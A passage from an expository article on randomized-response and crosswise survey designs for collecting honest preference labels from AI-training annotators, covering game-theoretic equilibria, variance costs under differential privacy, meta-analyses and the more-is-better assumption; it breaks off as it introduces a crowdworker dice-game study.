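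Partial honesty can badly distort the estimate. Suppose every annotator in the immigration example has a ratio of 0.40, slightly less than the 0.44 that the spinner requires. If everyone else were honest, a person who should say "yes" would be better off lying, so some say "no" instead. This makes "no" more suspicious, and once about 14% of those people have switched, the gap has narrowed to 40 points and lying no longer helps. The developer then counts about 344 "yes" replies out of 1,000 instead of 400, and Warner's formula gives 19% instead of 30%, while direct questioning of the same people would have given zero.

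Randomization raised the estimate from zero to 19% in this example, but the estimate still misses more than a third of the people who prefer the blunt answer. Survey researchers often treat a higher estimate of an embarrassing trait as a more truthful one, which is called the more-is-better assumption. Blume and colleagues object that a higher estimate can come from an equilibrium in which people are still lying. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.73 would have made full honesty worthwhile, but a developer who doesn't know the ratio can't find that value in advance. Real annotators also differ, so a design that satisfied the most reluctant of them might have to be extremely noisy.

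### Squares, triangles and 304 students

Blume and colleagues then tested the game with 304 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Half were respondents and half were interviewers, and they played 40 rounds with changing partners. In each round, a computer drew a square or a triangle with equal probability and showed it only to the respondent. The square stood for the stigmatized trait. In the direct version, the computer always asked whether the shape was a triangle. In the randomized version, it asked about the square 40% of the time and about the triangle 60% of the time, and the interviewer saw the reply but not the question. The interviewer then estimated the probability that the shape was a square.

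The experiment used money to represent conscience and shame. A respondent earned 50 units for a true reply in some sessions and 25 in others, and lost two units for every percentage point that the interviewer assigned to the square. The ratio of h to s was one quarter with the larger reward and one eighth with the smaller. The theory predicted that direct questioning would reveal nothing at either ratio. Under randomization, full honesty could be an equilibrium only with the larger reward.

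The table shows behavior in the last 20 rounds. The information scale runs from 0, where the interviewer learns nothing about the shape from the reply, to 1, where the interviewer learns the shape completely.

| Method and reward for truth | Truthful when holding a square | Truthful when holding a triangle | Information per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 50 units | 37% | 98% | 0.173 |
| Randomized, 50 units | 89% | 90% | 0.026 |
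| Direct, 25 units | 19% | 98% | 0.080 |
| Randomized, 25 units | 79% | 84% | 0.016 |

Randomization made people with a square far more truthful, as Warner had hoped, but it made people with a triangle somewhat less truthful. Since the question about the triangle came up more often, "no" was the more suspicious reply, and respondents lied mostly when it was the true one. When the true reply was "yes", they gave it at least 93% of the time in every case. But when people with a triangle were asked about the square, they truthfully answered "no" only 78% of the time with the larger reward and 63% with the smaller one.

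The interviewer nevertheless learned more from direct questioning. Many people with a square admitted it against their financial interest, perhaps because they disliked lying, and under direct questioning an admission was nearly conclusive. The randomized replies could not have been very informative, since even complete honesty would have yielded only about 0.03 on this scale. This comparison is a little unfair to randomized response, which is supposed to reveal little about each person. Blume and colleagues' supplement shows that, in theory, the best equilibrium with randomization conveys more than the best one without it whenever the ratio is below about 0.74.

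A developer would care more about the group total, and those results are worse. The true share of squares was 50%. Taking the direct replies at face value gives about 19% with the larger reward and 10% with the smaller one. Applying Warner's formula to the randomized replies gives about 8% with the larger reward and an impossible negative number with the smaller one. Because the odds were close to even, at 40 to 60, the formula multiplies any excess of "yes" replies by five, so a modest amount of lying makes the estimate badly wrong. At p = 0.75 it would multiply the excess by only two, but these payments would then have given respondents more reason to lie.

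In the published version (2019), Blume and colleagues conclude that behavior best fitted the partly truthful equilibria. In *Mediated Talk* (2024), Blume and colleagues add that this finding undermines estimates of population shares that assume honest replies. The experiment is a limited guide to annotation because a square carries no real stigma. The experimenters could also pay for honesty because their computer knew the shape. A developer cannot see an annotator's real preference, so the annotator has to value honesty herself.

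### If honesty is worth nothing

If h is zero, the spinner has no effect on her choice. She gives whichever reply will make her look better, wherever the pointer lands. For this reason, the theory in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024), which studies employees who fear retaliation for what they report, predicts that randomized response will do no better than direct questioning.

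Noise can still help such people if it doesn't require their cooperation. Blume and colleagues retell an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a messenger pigeon gets lost half the time. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether one was sent, and the sender didn't have to follow any instruction to create that doubt. Chassang and Zehnder's equivalent is hard garbling, in which the survey itself alters some answers after people give them. An annotation platform could likewise flip a known fraction of sensitive labels after the annotator clicks, although she would have to trust the software to do it.

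In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, hard garbling improved on direct questioning, but randomized response also worked better than predicted. That advantage did not last when players could learn from other people's experience, because their behavior moved towards the equilibrium. In the 2019 version of their paper, they conclude that organizations cannot use randomized response systematically. Annotators who do the same work for months and compare notes with colleagues could also learn that they can ignore the spinner.

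## The statistical price of randomized answers

If annotators follow the spinner every time, Warner's formula gives the right share on average, but any one estimate is likely to be further from the truth than an estimate from honest answers to a direct question. *Randomized Response Techniques* calls this inefficiency the most serious limitation of Warner's design. Some algebra gives its exact size and shows how much dishonesty randomization has to remove before it is worth using.

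### Where the extra variance comes from

Variance measures how widely an estimate would scatter if a developer repeated the whole exercise many times. Its square root, the standard error, is roughly the size of a typical miss. If λ is the expected share of "yes" replies, the observed share among n annotators has a variance of λ(1 − λ)/n. Warner's estimator adds a constant to the observed share, which has no effect on the scatter, and then divides by 2p − 1, which divides the variance by the square of that number:

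variance = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

Since λ is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), multiplying out gives λ(1 − λ) = (2p − 1)²π(1 − π) + p(1 − p). The variance therefore splits into two terms:

variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first is ordinary sampling variance, which depends on who is in the sample and would be just as large if people were asked directly and answered honestly. The second is the variance added by the spinner.

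In the immigration example, with 1,000 annotators, a true share of 30% and p = 0.75, the first term is 0.21/1,000 and the second is 0.75/1,000. The standard error rises from 1.4 percentage points under honest direct questioning to 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 27%–33% to 24%–36%. Because the total variance is about 4.57 times as large, the developer would need about 4,570 randomized answers to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct ones.

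The variance added by the spinner does not depend on π, so randomization increases the required sample size by the largest factor when a view is rare. If only 5% of annotators preferred the blunt answer, direct questioning would have little variance, and it would take about 16,800 randomized answers to match the precision of 1,000 direct ones.

### The price of a given epsilon

A developer who starts from a privacy limit can work backwards to p. For Warner's design, p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε). When annotators divide evenly between the two answers, the number of randomized answers needed to replace one honest direct answer simplifies to

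multiplier = 1/(2p − 1)² = ((e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1))²

The table also gives the multiplier for less even splits.

| Epsilon | p | Even split | 30% prefer the blunt answer | 5% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 83 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The number of randomized answers needed to match one direct answer rises steeply as epsilon falls, reaching about 400 at an epsilon of 0.1 when preferences are evenly split. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (Karmakar and Ghosh, 2025) reports that statistical analyses typically use an epsilon between 0.001 and 1. Few annotation budgets could cover the answers needed in the lower part of that range.

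A developer can't avoid this by finding a spinner that adds less noise and is equally private. The developer estimates the share of people who prefer the blunt answer from how much more often they say "yes" than everyone else does. A suspicious manager would use the same difference to guess one person's preference, so widening it helps both of them. Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016) prove in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* that the most accurate design within a given limit on epsilon always reaches that limit, provided the true share is neither 0% nor 100%.

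### Comparing the designs at equal protection

Some designs seem to need far fewer answers than Warner's for the same precision. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and van der Heijden (2005), in *How to Improve the Efficiency of Randomised Response Designs*, compared six designs and found that the forced-response design and the unrelated-question design with a known answer rate were the most efficient, while Warner's was among the least efficient. They advise setting the proportion of forced replies that are "yes" close to the expected share of people with the sensitive trait. If that share is 20% and three quarters of replies are honest, the forced-response design needs fewer than twice as many answers as direct questioning. Warner's design with p at 0.75 needs 5.7 times as many.

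But this comparison uses the same p for both designs, and p means something different in each. In the forced-response design, p is the chance that the dice roll requires a truthful answer. In Warner's, it is the chance that the spinner points to one statement instead of its opposite. Nayak and Adeshiyan (2007), in *On Randomized Response Surveys of Binary Characteristics Using Polychotomous Response Variables*, call comparisons at the same p unfair for this reason. They describe any design with two possible replies by a, the chance that a person with the trait gives the riskier reply, and b, the chance that a person without it does. The variance is λ(1 − λ)/(n(a − b)²), and privacy also depends on the design only through a and b. With the recommended forced-response settings, a is 0.80 and b is 0.05. A "yes" is therefore 16 times as likely from a person with the trait as from a person without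 it, which makes epsilon 2.8, compared with 1.1 for Warner's spinner.

The same formula gives how much precision each design loses in the immigration example. The third column uses the odds from the earlier sections. The fourth shows the loss after adding enough noise to bring every design to Warner's epsilon, while keeping the question about August and the two-to-one ratio of forced "yes" to forced "no" replies.

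| Design | Epsilon at the earlier odds | Answers needed to match 1,000 direct ones | Answers needed if epsilon is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated-question | 3.6 | 1,570 | 23,200 |
| Forced-response | 2.3 | 2,020 | 7,430 |
| Warner's design and crosswise model | 1.1 | 4,570 | 4,570 |

The ranking reverses completely. The question about August does especially badly because so few people answer "yes" to it. To keep a "yes" from revealing too much, the developer has to ask about 85% of annotators the harmless question and learns nothing from them.

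Better settings would remove these differences. If half the replies are forced, split equally between "yes" and "no", the forced-response design becomes statistically identical to Warner's with p at 0.75. The unrelated-question design does too if half the annotators get a harmless question that half the population would answer "yes". Han and Hashimoto note that Warner's symmetrical odds give the lowest variance, so no design with two possible replies can do better at the same epsilon.

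Karmakar and Ghosh reached a similar ranking at an epsilon of 1. With 809 respondents, Warner's design would have an 80% chance of detecting that a share was 20% rather than 10%, compared with 76% for the forced-response design and 66% for the unrelated-question design. The forced-response design does worse than Warner's here only because Karmakar and Ghosh used unequal odds for the two forced replies. They also calculated that Höglinger and Jann's forced-response survey of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had an epsilon of about 2.3. With its 1,602 respondents, the survey could have used an epsilon of 1 and still had over a 90% chance of detecting the same difference.

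Epsilon treats both replies as equally revealing, but an annotator may need protection only when she says "yes". In that case, the developer could have everyone who prefers the blunt answer say "yes", along with a randomly chosen third of the others. A "yes" would raise a manager's suspicion from 30% to 56%, the same as with Warner's spinner, but the developer would need only about 2,670 answers to match the precision of 1,000 direct ones. Nayak and Adeshiyan measure protection by the most incriminating reply, and by that standard this is the best design available.

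However, a "no" would now clear an annotator completely, so in Ljungqvist's model the ratio needed for honesty rises from 0.44 to 0.56. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues similarly argue that, in a design of this type by the statistician Naurang Mangat, people with the trait have more reason to lie because their privacy depends entirely on other people following the instructions.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also suggest taking advantage of people's poor intuitions about probability. In the forced-response dice game, respondents must answer truthfully on six of the eleven possible totals, so they may think the odds of this are nearly even, although those totals come up 75% of the time. This gives the developer more precise data, but annotators get less protection than they think.

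Warner's design and the crosswise model have the same variance, so variance is no basis for choosing between them. But *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that researchers consider the crosswise model more prone to random answering, an effect not included in any of the figures above.

### How much bias has to disappear

Direct questioning gives more precise estimates than randomized response, but they may be biased. Bias is the gap between the true share and the share a method would find on average. The usual way to weigh imprecision against bias is mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

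With 1,000 annotators who all follow the spinner, the randomized estimate has a mean squared error of 0.00096, all of it variance. Direct questioning has a variance of about 0.0002, so it is less accurate than the randomized estimate once its squared bias exceeds roughly 0.00076. That is a bias of about 2.8 points, which occurs when about one in eleven of the annotators who prefer the blunt answer choose the cautious one instead. If a third of them do so, the typical error is about 10 points for direct questioning and 3 for the spinner.

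Full honesty under randomization is optimistic. If randomization removes only half the bias, it pays when the original bias is above about 3.2 points. More generally, if a fraction k of the bias remains, the break-even point in this example is approximately

√(0.75 / (n(1 − k²)))

Removing half the bias is nearly as good as removing all of it, because halving the bias cuts its square to a quarter. But if randomization removes only a tenth of the bias, the threshold rises to 6.3 points.

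The threshold also depends on the number of answers. More answers reduce the noise from the spinner but not the bias in direct questioning.

| Number of answers | Break-even bias if randomization removes all of it | If it removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 16,000 | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |

Warner gave an example in which 60% of people belong to the sensitive group and a tenth of its members deny it. With a very noisy spinner (p = 0.6), randomization has 1.62 times the mean squared error of direct questioning for 1,000 respondents, but 0.84 times for 2,000.

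These comparisons assume that both methods collect the same number of answers. A randomized answer probably takes longer, but this makes little difference. If the developer could collect 2,000 direct answers in the time needed for 1,000 randomized ones, the first threshold would rise only from 2.8 to 2.9 points.

Randomization is harder to justify for rare views. When 5% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, the break-even bias with 1,000 answers is still about 2.8 points, but direct questioning can underestimate that share by at most 5 points. Randomization would therefore help only if more than half of the annotators with that preference hid it when asked directly.

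Randomization also can't improve an average that is already right. If annotators are evenly split and the same proportion on each side misreport, their errors cancel in the average, so direct questioning has no bias even though the misreported labels are still wrong. In Warner's tables, randomization then has 25 times the mean squared error of direct questioning at p = 0.6 and 6.25 times at p = 0.7, even if half of all the direct answers are false.

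Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, treat the choice between direct and indirect questions as the same trade-off. They reviewed 30 years of list experiments, in which respondents report how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. The bias in direct questions was typically smaller than 10 percentage points and in some areas close to zero. They conclude that at typical sample sizes, list experiments are far less accurate than direct questions by mean squared error, even if unbiased. This suggests that a developer with 1,000 answers should not assume the bias is above the break-even point, although the review did not measure bias in preference labels.

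A small trial also would not reliably show whether randomization is justified. If a developer questioned 1,000 annotators directly and another 1,000 with the spinner, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The estimates would have to differ by about 6.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trial would therefore usually miss a bias of 4 points, which would be large enough to justify randomization.

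### Three labels on one comparison

The calculations so far concern a share estimated from hundreds or thousands of answers. Preference datasets usually have far fewer labels per comparison. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected three labels for each pair of responses. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single label for most comparisons, while others have three to five.

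With three labels and p at 0.75, Warner's formula can produce only four estimates of the share who prefer the blunt answer: −50%, 17%, 83% and 150%. With one label, it can produce only −50% or 150%. Taking the majority label instead is also unreliable. Even if every annotator preferred the blunt answer, a majority of three randomized labels would favor the cautious one 16% of the time.

Real disagreement among annotators makes the problem worse. When 70% of annotators prefer the cautious answer, a majority vote of three honest direct labels picks that answer 78% of the time. With randomized labels, the vote picks it 65% of the time with three labels and 73% with nine. The developer would need about 15 randomized labels to match three direct ones.

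Three direct labels are few even without randomization. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that averages from three or four raters per item were only moderately reliable. Good reliability took about nine raters when people listened to the answers, and nine were not quite enough when people read them. Applying the multiplier of 4.57 to nine raters suggests about 40 randomized labels per comparison, but this conversion is rough because those ratings were on a continuous scale.

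Averages across many comparisons are more reliable than individual labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each comparison. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet ranking six AI models by either group's labels gave the same order. Jha cautions that this result depended partly on how far apart the models were, and estimates that with ten models, switching between the groups would change at least one model's position 86% of the time.

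Randomization would make even six models hard to rank reliably. With 1,000 randomized labels per model at p = 0.75, each model's win rate would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, and four of the five gaps between neighboring models were smaller than that. A developer could still use such labels to estimate how often annotators prefer blunt answers across a set of political prompts, since the noise averages out. A reward model also pools many comparisons, but it has to learn which features of an answer people prefer, not just estimate one overall rate.

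## What the meta-analyses find

With 1,000 answers, the noise that Warner's spinner adds is justified only if the spinner removes about three percentage points of bias or more. Meta-analyses by three teams have pooled the results of many survey experiments on how much randomized response changes people's answers. All three found that, on average, people admit to more with randomized response or the crosswise model than when asked directly. But more admissions do not necessarily mean more honest answers, and when people choose between AI outputs, it is often unclear what would count as an admission.

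### Six tests against records

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found 38 usable studies from 35 years of research. In six of them, researchers had records showing that every respondent had the sensitive trait, so any denial was a wrong answer. Randomized response hides who lied, but researchers can still estimate the share of wrong answers by subtracting the estimated share of people with the trait from 100%.

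On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response and 49% with other methods. The 49% appears to be a plain average of four methods: 42% for face-to-face interviews, 46% for telephone interviews, 47% for self-completed questionnaires and 62% for questionnaires on a computer. Five studies used face-to-face interviews, but only one tested each of the other methods, so the single computer result raises the average considerably. Weighting each method by its number of studies gives about 46%. The error rate for randomized response is only four points lower than for face-to-face interviews, and both of these averages have a standard error of about 10 points.

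The individual results were mixed. Horvitz, Shah and Simmons tested only randomized response and found 17% wrong answers. Five other teams tested both randomized response and direct questioning: Lamb and Stem, Locander and colleagues, van der Heijden and colleagues, Tracy and Fox, and Kulka and colleagues.

| Study | Wrong answers with randomized response | Wrong answers with direct questions |
|---|---|---|
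| Lamb and Stem | 11% | 25% face to face |
| Locander and colleagues | 20% | 32% face to face and by telephone, 35% on a questionnaire |
| van der Heijden and colleagues | 51% and 54% (two designs) | 75% face to face, 81% on a computer |
| Tracy and Fox | 43% | 40% face to face |
| Kulka and colleagues | 28% | 16% face to face |

Randomized response did better in three of these studies and worse in two. The largest gain came from van der Heijden and colleagues' study of social security fraud, in which about half of the answers were still wrong.

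Everyone in these samples also had the trait, so a false positive was impossible. Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, warn that such "guilty only" samples can mislead. Suppose everyone ignored Warner's spinner and answered by flipping a coin. The formula would give an estimate of 50%, so half the answers would count as wrong. If three quarters of people answer the direct question falsely, that would look like a large improvement, even though nobody had become more honest. With the forced-response dice described earlier, 56% of the coin-flip answers would count as wrong. The fraud study's figures of 51% and 54% do not show that its respondents answered this way, but a sample without innocent people cannot rule it out.

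### Thirty-two comparisons without records

The other 32 studies had no records to check answers against. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues therefore relied on the more-is-better assumption, which treats the higher estimate as the more accurate one. By that standard, randomized response did better on 168 of 226 items, or about three quarters.

The meta-analysts converted each share to a probit score so they could compare common traits with rare ones. A probit score is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. A share of 50% scores 0, 20% scores −0.84, and 5% scores −1.64. The average gain from randomized response was 0.28 on this scale, enough to raise a direct estimate of 20% to about 29%.

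The size of the gain depended on the method that randomized response was up against.

| Compared with | Comparisons | Average gain | What a direct estimate of 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interviews | 23 | 0.39 | 33% |
| Self-completed questionnaires | 13 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Telephone interviews | 3 | 0.23 | 27% |

Two further comparisons tested randomized response against list experiments, and one tested it against a scenario-based method. Both alternatives produced slightly higher estimates than randomized response, but the differences were not significant. List experiments have a similar record against direct questions. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* found that they raised the probability of a respondent selecting a sensitive item by 8.9 percentage points.

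In 26 of the 42 comparisons, randomized response was compared with a method that involved an interviewer. Annotators usually work alone at a screen, so the gain over self-completed questionnaires is more relevant to them, but the evidence for it is weaker. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues report this gain of 0.24 as significant at p = 0.04, but they used a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

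Four university staff members also rated how sensitive each topic was, from 0 (no reason to expect socially desirable answers) to 4 (hardly any hope of an honest answer). The average gain was 0.20 for topics rated 1, roughly 0.3 for those rated 2 or 3, and 0.40 for those rated 4. One would expect this pattern if randomized response worked by making people feel safer.

When Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues added sensitivity to their statistical model, the gain over self-completed questionnaires fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and was no longer significant. The 0.05 seems to be the model's prediction for a topic with a sensitivity rating of 0, where there would be nothing to hide. The model adds 0.07 for each point of sensitivity, so it predicts a gain of 0.12 for a topic rated 1 and 0.33 for one rated 4. In the six studies with records, controlling for sensitivity cut the error of randomized response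 from 38% to 4%. The 4% also appears to be a prediction for a topic rated 0, although Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues describe it as an average across studies.

The results varied far more than chance would explain. Based on the reported variances, true gains over self-completed questionnaires have a standard deviation of about 0.44, nearly twice the average gain. If those gains follow a normal distribution, randomized response would give a lower estimate than the questionnaire in about three comparisons out of ten. The researchers tried to explain the variation by study quality, topic, the type of chance device and the odds it used, but none of these improved the model. They concluded that randomized response is not yet under researchers' control. One possible cause is how well respondents understood the instructions, which published studies seldom described. A developer who adopted the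 method therefore could not count on the average gain.

### Two averages for the crosswise model

The crosswise model is too recent for that review, but two meta-analyses of it were published in 2021. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items from 33 publications. The crosswise estimates were higher by 4.88 on average (95% confidence interval 4.56 to 5.21). *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies and pooled 89 items from 34 comparisons. The average gain was 0.49.

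Sagoe and colleagues' figure is in probit scores, whereas the 4.88 is in percentage points. It could hardly be a probit score, since a gain of that size would turn an estimate of 1% into one above 99%. If the crosswise model's whole 4.88-point gain came from removing bias, the method would pass the break-even point in the immigration example with 1,000 answers but not with 250.

Sagoe and colleagues object to averaging differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% then counts the same as a rise from 40% to 44%. On the probit scale, the first rise is about seven times as large as the second. The probit scale is better for comparing effects on rare and common traits, but a developer who wants to know how many annotators prefer an answer cares about the error in percentage points.

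The scales do not fully explain the difference between the averages. A gain of 0.49 equals about five percentage points when the direct estimate is around 3%, 11 points when it is 10%, and 16 points when it is 20%. Unless most direct estimates were very low, the teams must also have weighted or selected their data differently. Sagoe and colleagues covered all but five of the works that Schnell and Thomas used, but pooled fewer items.

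Some of the larger average may also come from how they handled estimates of zero. The probit score of 0% is minus infinity, so they replaced it with −3.5 for the three items that nobody admitted to under direct questioning. One of these items came from a study by Höglinger and Diekmann, who asked about having Chagas disease and living with a donated organ because almost nobody in the population did either. Wolter and Diekmann report that the crosswise estimates in that study were 5% and 8%, which can only be errors. If the item was one of these two, the meta-analysis counted a false positive as a gain of about 2, four times the average.

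Both teams also looked at where the gains were largest. Schnell and Thomas found smaller gains in general populations and in nonprobability samples, which are not drawn at random from a population. They suspect that education matters, since the difference between the methods tends to appear among highly educated people such as students. They therefore question whether the crosswise model improves estimates in the general population at all.

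Sagoe and colleagues found that gains grew with sensitivity, as Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues had. But they inferred sensitivity from the direct estimates rather than from people's ratings of the topics. They assumed that an item was more sensitive the further its direct estimate was from 50%, reasoning that people tend to see rare behavior as a departure from the norm. Where the direct estimate was close to 50%, the two methods gave much the same result. The strength of the relationship is unclear, because the paper reports a slope of 0.08 but a standard error and test statistic that imply a slope of about 0.56.

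Careless respondents who answer at random could also produce the pattern that Sagoe and colleagues take as evidence of greater candor on sensitive topics, because random answers pull crosswise estimates towards 50%. Suppose direct questioning is perfectly accurate and a tenth of the crosswise respondents answer at random. A true share of 5% would become 9.5%, a gain of 0.33 on the probit scale. A share of 45% would become 45.5%, a gain of 0.01, and a share of 50% would not change. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues' finding about sensitivity is more convincing because the ratings they used do not depend on the estimates in this way.

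Sagoe and colleagues call the crosswise model a promising tool and argue that researchers should simplify it instead of returning to direct questions. Schnell and Thomas are more doubtful, especially about ordinary survey samples. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, think both reviews are too positive because both depend on comparisons that count a higher estimate as success.

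### Two ways to raise an estimate

The more-is-better assumption starts from a reasonable idea. Few people falsely confess to theft when someone asks them directly, so if a new method finds more thieves, it has probably persuaded some of them to stop lying. But a randomized estimate can also rise because the method wrongly counts people who have nothing to confess. If π is the true share of people with the trait,

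estimated share = π × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − π) × false positive rate

The false negative rate is the proportion of people with the trait whom the method misses, and the false positive rate is the proportion of people without it whom the method wrongly counts as having it. When a trait is rare, far more people lack it than have it, so even a low false positive rate can produce more errors than a high false negative rate.

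For example, suppose 10% of annotators prefer an offensive joke to a duller reply, and half of them hide it when asked directly, so direct questioning finds 5%. Suppose a crosswise survey makes nobody more candid but has a 5% false positive rate among the 90% who don't have the preference. Its estimate is 5% plus 4.5%, or 9.5%. The false positives bring the estimate close to the true 10% and make the survey look like a clear improvement, although the annotators who hid the preference still hide it.

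Random answering alone could account for the average that Schnell and Thomas found. If a share r of respondents answer at random and π is the true share with the trait, the crosswise estimate becomes (1 − r) × π + r/2. For a trait that 10% of people have, 12% of respondents answering at random would add about 4.8 percentage points. Similar errors affect the designs in the older review. If everyone answered by flipping a coin, the unrelated-question design with the question about August would give an estimate of 64%.

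Many researchers who used the crosswise model noticed the problem. Sagoe and colleagues counted 39 studies that started from the more-is-better assumption, and in 17 of them the researchers concluded that more is not always better. Yet only eight of the 45 studies assessed how the results change when people do not follow the instructions.

A newer meta-analysis shows how hard it is to account for people who disobey the instructions. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 55 estimates from 34 studies that used randomized response and related methods. They wanted to estimate how many athletes dope, not to find out whether these methods make athletes more candid. Several of the studies used a design that also estimates how many people disobey the instructions. This design gives a range for doping. The low end counts only honest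 admissions, and the high end adds everyone who disobeyed. The researchers took the midpoint, which assumes that half of those who disobeyed were doping.

Walzenbach and Hinz propose a way to tell candor from random answering without access to anyone's records. They use questions for which the two should move the estimate in opposite directions. Running a red light, for example, is embarrassing but common. If 85% of people admit to it when asked directly, candor should push the estimate above 85%, while random answering should pull it down towards 50%. Giving blood is admirable but uncommon, so candor should lower the estimate and random answering should raise it. Most crosswise studies asked about things that are embarrassing and rare, such as having been arrested, for which both would raise the estimate. The few tests designed to separate the two disagree. Walzenbach and Hinz found no sign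 of reduced bias in theirs, while Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, report evidence that the method is valid.

### Which preference is the embarrassing one?

Even without random answering, the more-is-better assumption requires researchers to know in advance which answer people are hiding. This is easy for most survey topics. For example, people understate how much they steal and overstate how often they volunteer. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reversed the scoring for topics on which they expected boasting, including charity, environmental behavior and attitudes to halfway houses for offenders, so that a lower estimate counted as an improvement. They felt able to do this because all their raters agreed on the direction of the distortion.

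Annotators would not always agree on which of two AI outputs is risky to prefer. Some comparisons have an obvious risky side, such as the offensive joke. But when one answer affirms religious faith and the other is secular, an annotator with devout colleagues and one with secular colleagues may feel pressure in opposite directions. The shares of annotators preferring each answer add up to 100%, so a gain for one answer is a loss for the other. A developer who doesn't know which preference people are hiding cannot tell whether the change is an improvement.

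The immigration example has the same difficulty. Some annotators might choose the blunt answer because they think the client dislikes evasive chatbots. Suppose 300 of 1,000 annotators really prefer the blunt answer, but 100 of them choose the cautious one for fear of seeming prejudiced, and 200 of the other 700 choose the blunt one to please the client. Under direct questioning, 40% would say they prefer the blunt answer. If randomized response made everyone honest, the estimate would fall to the correct 30%, and a researcher who had marked bluntness as the embarrassing preference would conclude that the method had failed.

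Opposite pressures can also hide the effect when a researcher averages across groups. If 30% of annotators in each of two countries prefer the blunt answer, fear of seeming prejudiced might lower the direct estimate to 20% in one country, while the wish to please the client might raise it to 40% in the other. Honest answers would raise the first estimate by 10 points and lower the second by 10, so the average change would be zero.

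Survey researchers have met this problem with more personal preferences. *Are self-reported fertility preferences biased?* describes a survey in Nigeria where 65% of women said they wanted to avoid getting pregnant when asked directly, compared with 49% or 57% in list experiments, depending on the list. Whether the lower figures are more honest depends on which answer the women felt they were supposed to give, and an outsider could easily misjudge that.

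A developer could avoid some of this by asking a panel, before collecting any labels, which answer would be riskier to choose, and then testing only the comparisons on which the panel agreed. Walzenbach and Hinz's method would also become simpler, because not choosing the risky answer means choosing the safe one. It would depend only on whether the risky answer already has a majority under direct questioning. If 60% of annotators openly choose it, more honest answers can only raise the estimate. But if nobody is hiding anything and a fifth of the annotators answer at random, a crosswise survey would give about 58%.

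The drawback is that annotators probably have less to fear from a preference that most of their colleagues openly record. A good result on such comparisons would show that annotators followed the instructions, but the method might still fail when only a small minority holds the risky preference, which is when self-censorship seems most likely.

### How much applies to paid online annotation

Choosing a blunt answer about immigration is probably less sensitive than admitting to the abortions, drug use and crimes covered in many of the older studies. For a topic rated 1 for sensitivity, the predicted gain of 0.12 over self-completed questionnaires would raise a direct estimate of 20% to about 23.5%. For a topic rated 4, the estimate would rise to about 30%. The smaller gain is only just above the break-even point for 1,000 answers, and its margin of error easily includes zero.

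The crosswise studies are closer to annotation work in setting, since 21 of the 45 ran online and nine used members of online panels. But Sagoe and colleagues had too few studies of each kind to examine the effect of setting properly. Annotators choose to sign up, so they are a nonprobability sample, and Schnell and Thomas found smaller gains in such samples. If Schnell and Thomas are right about education, the method might suit specialists with degrees better than a general crowd.

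Payment may make matters worse by attracting people who want to finish quickly. Wolter and Diekmann gave the same crosswise questions to German students, who could win book vouchers in a lottery, and to members of a commercial Swiss panel, who earned about one euro each. In the panel, 58% spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions page, compared with 27% of the students. The two groups also differed in age and education, so payment may not explain the difference. An annotation company can check people's work more closely than a survey panel does, but the usual checks work poorly on randomized labels.

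The tasks also differ. Each study of the crosswise model asked one to six sensitive questions, whereas an annotator may make dozens of comparisons and has more time to learn the procedure, tire of it or start to distrust it. Most of the questions concerned behavior. Sagoe and colleagues advise researchers to ask about facts and avoid value-laden items, but a preference between two answers about immigration is value-laden.

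The people in these studies also faced different risks from those annotators face. Sagoe and colleagues list 16 crosswise studies of university students but only one of employees. A student who admits to plagiarism in an anonymous survey has little reason to fear punishment from the researcher, while an annotator's employer sees her labels and decides whether she keeps working. That greater risk could make randomized response more useful to the annotator than to the student, or make her less willing to trust it.

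## Tests against known truth

Knowing the truth about respondents is the surest way to separate candor from error, but few researchers have known it. In the test closest to annotation work, researchers gave online crowdworkers a chance to cheat for money and then asked them whether they had.

### Two dice games

For *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) recruited 6,505 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 6,152 of them. The survey took about seven minutes and paid $1, and workers could win another $2 by rolling an online die.

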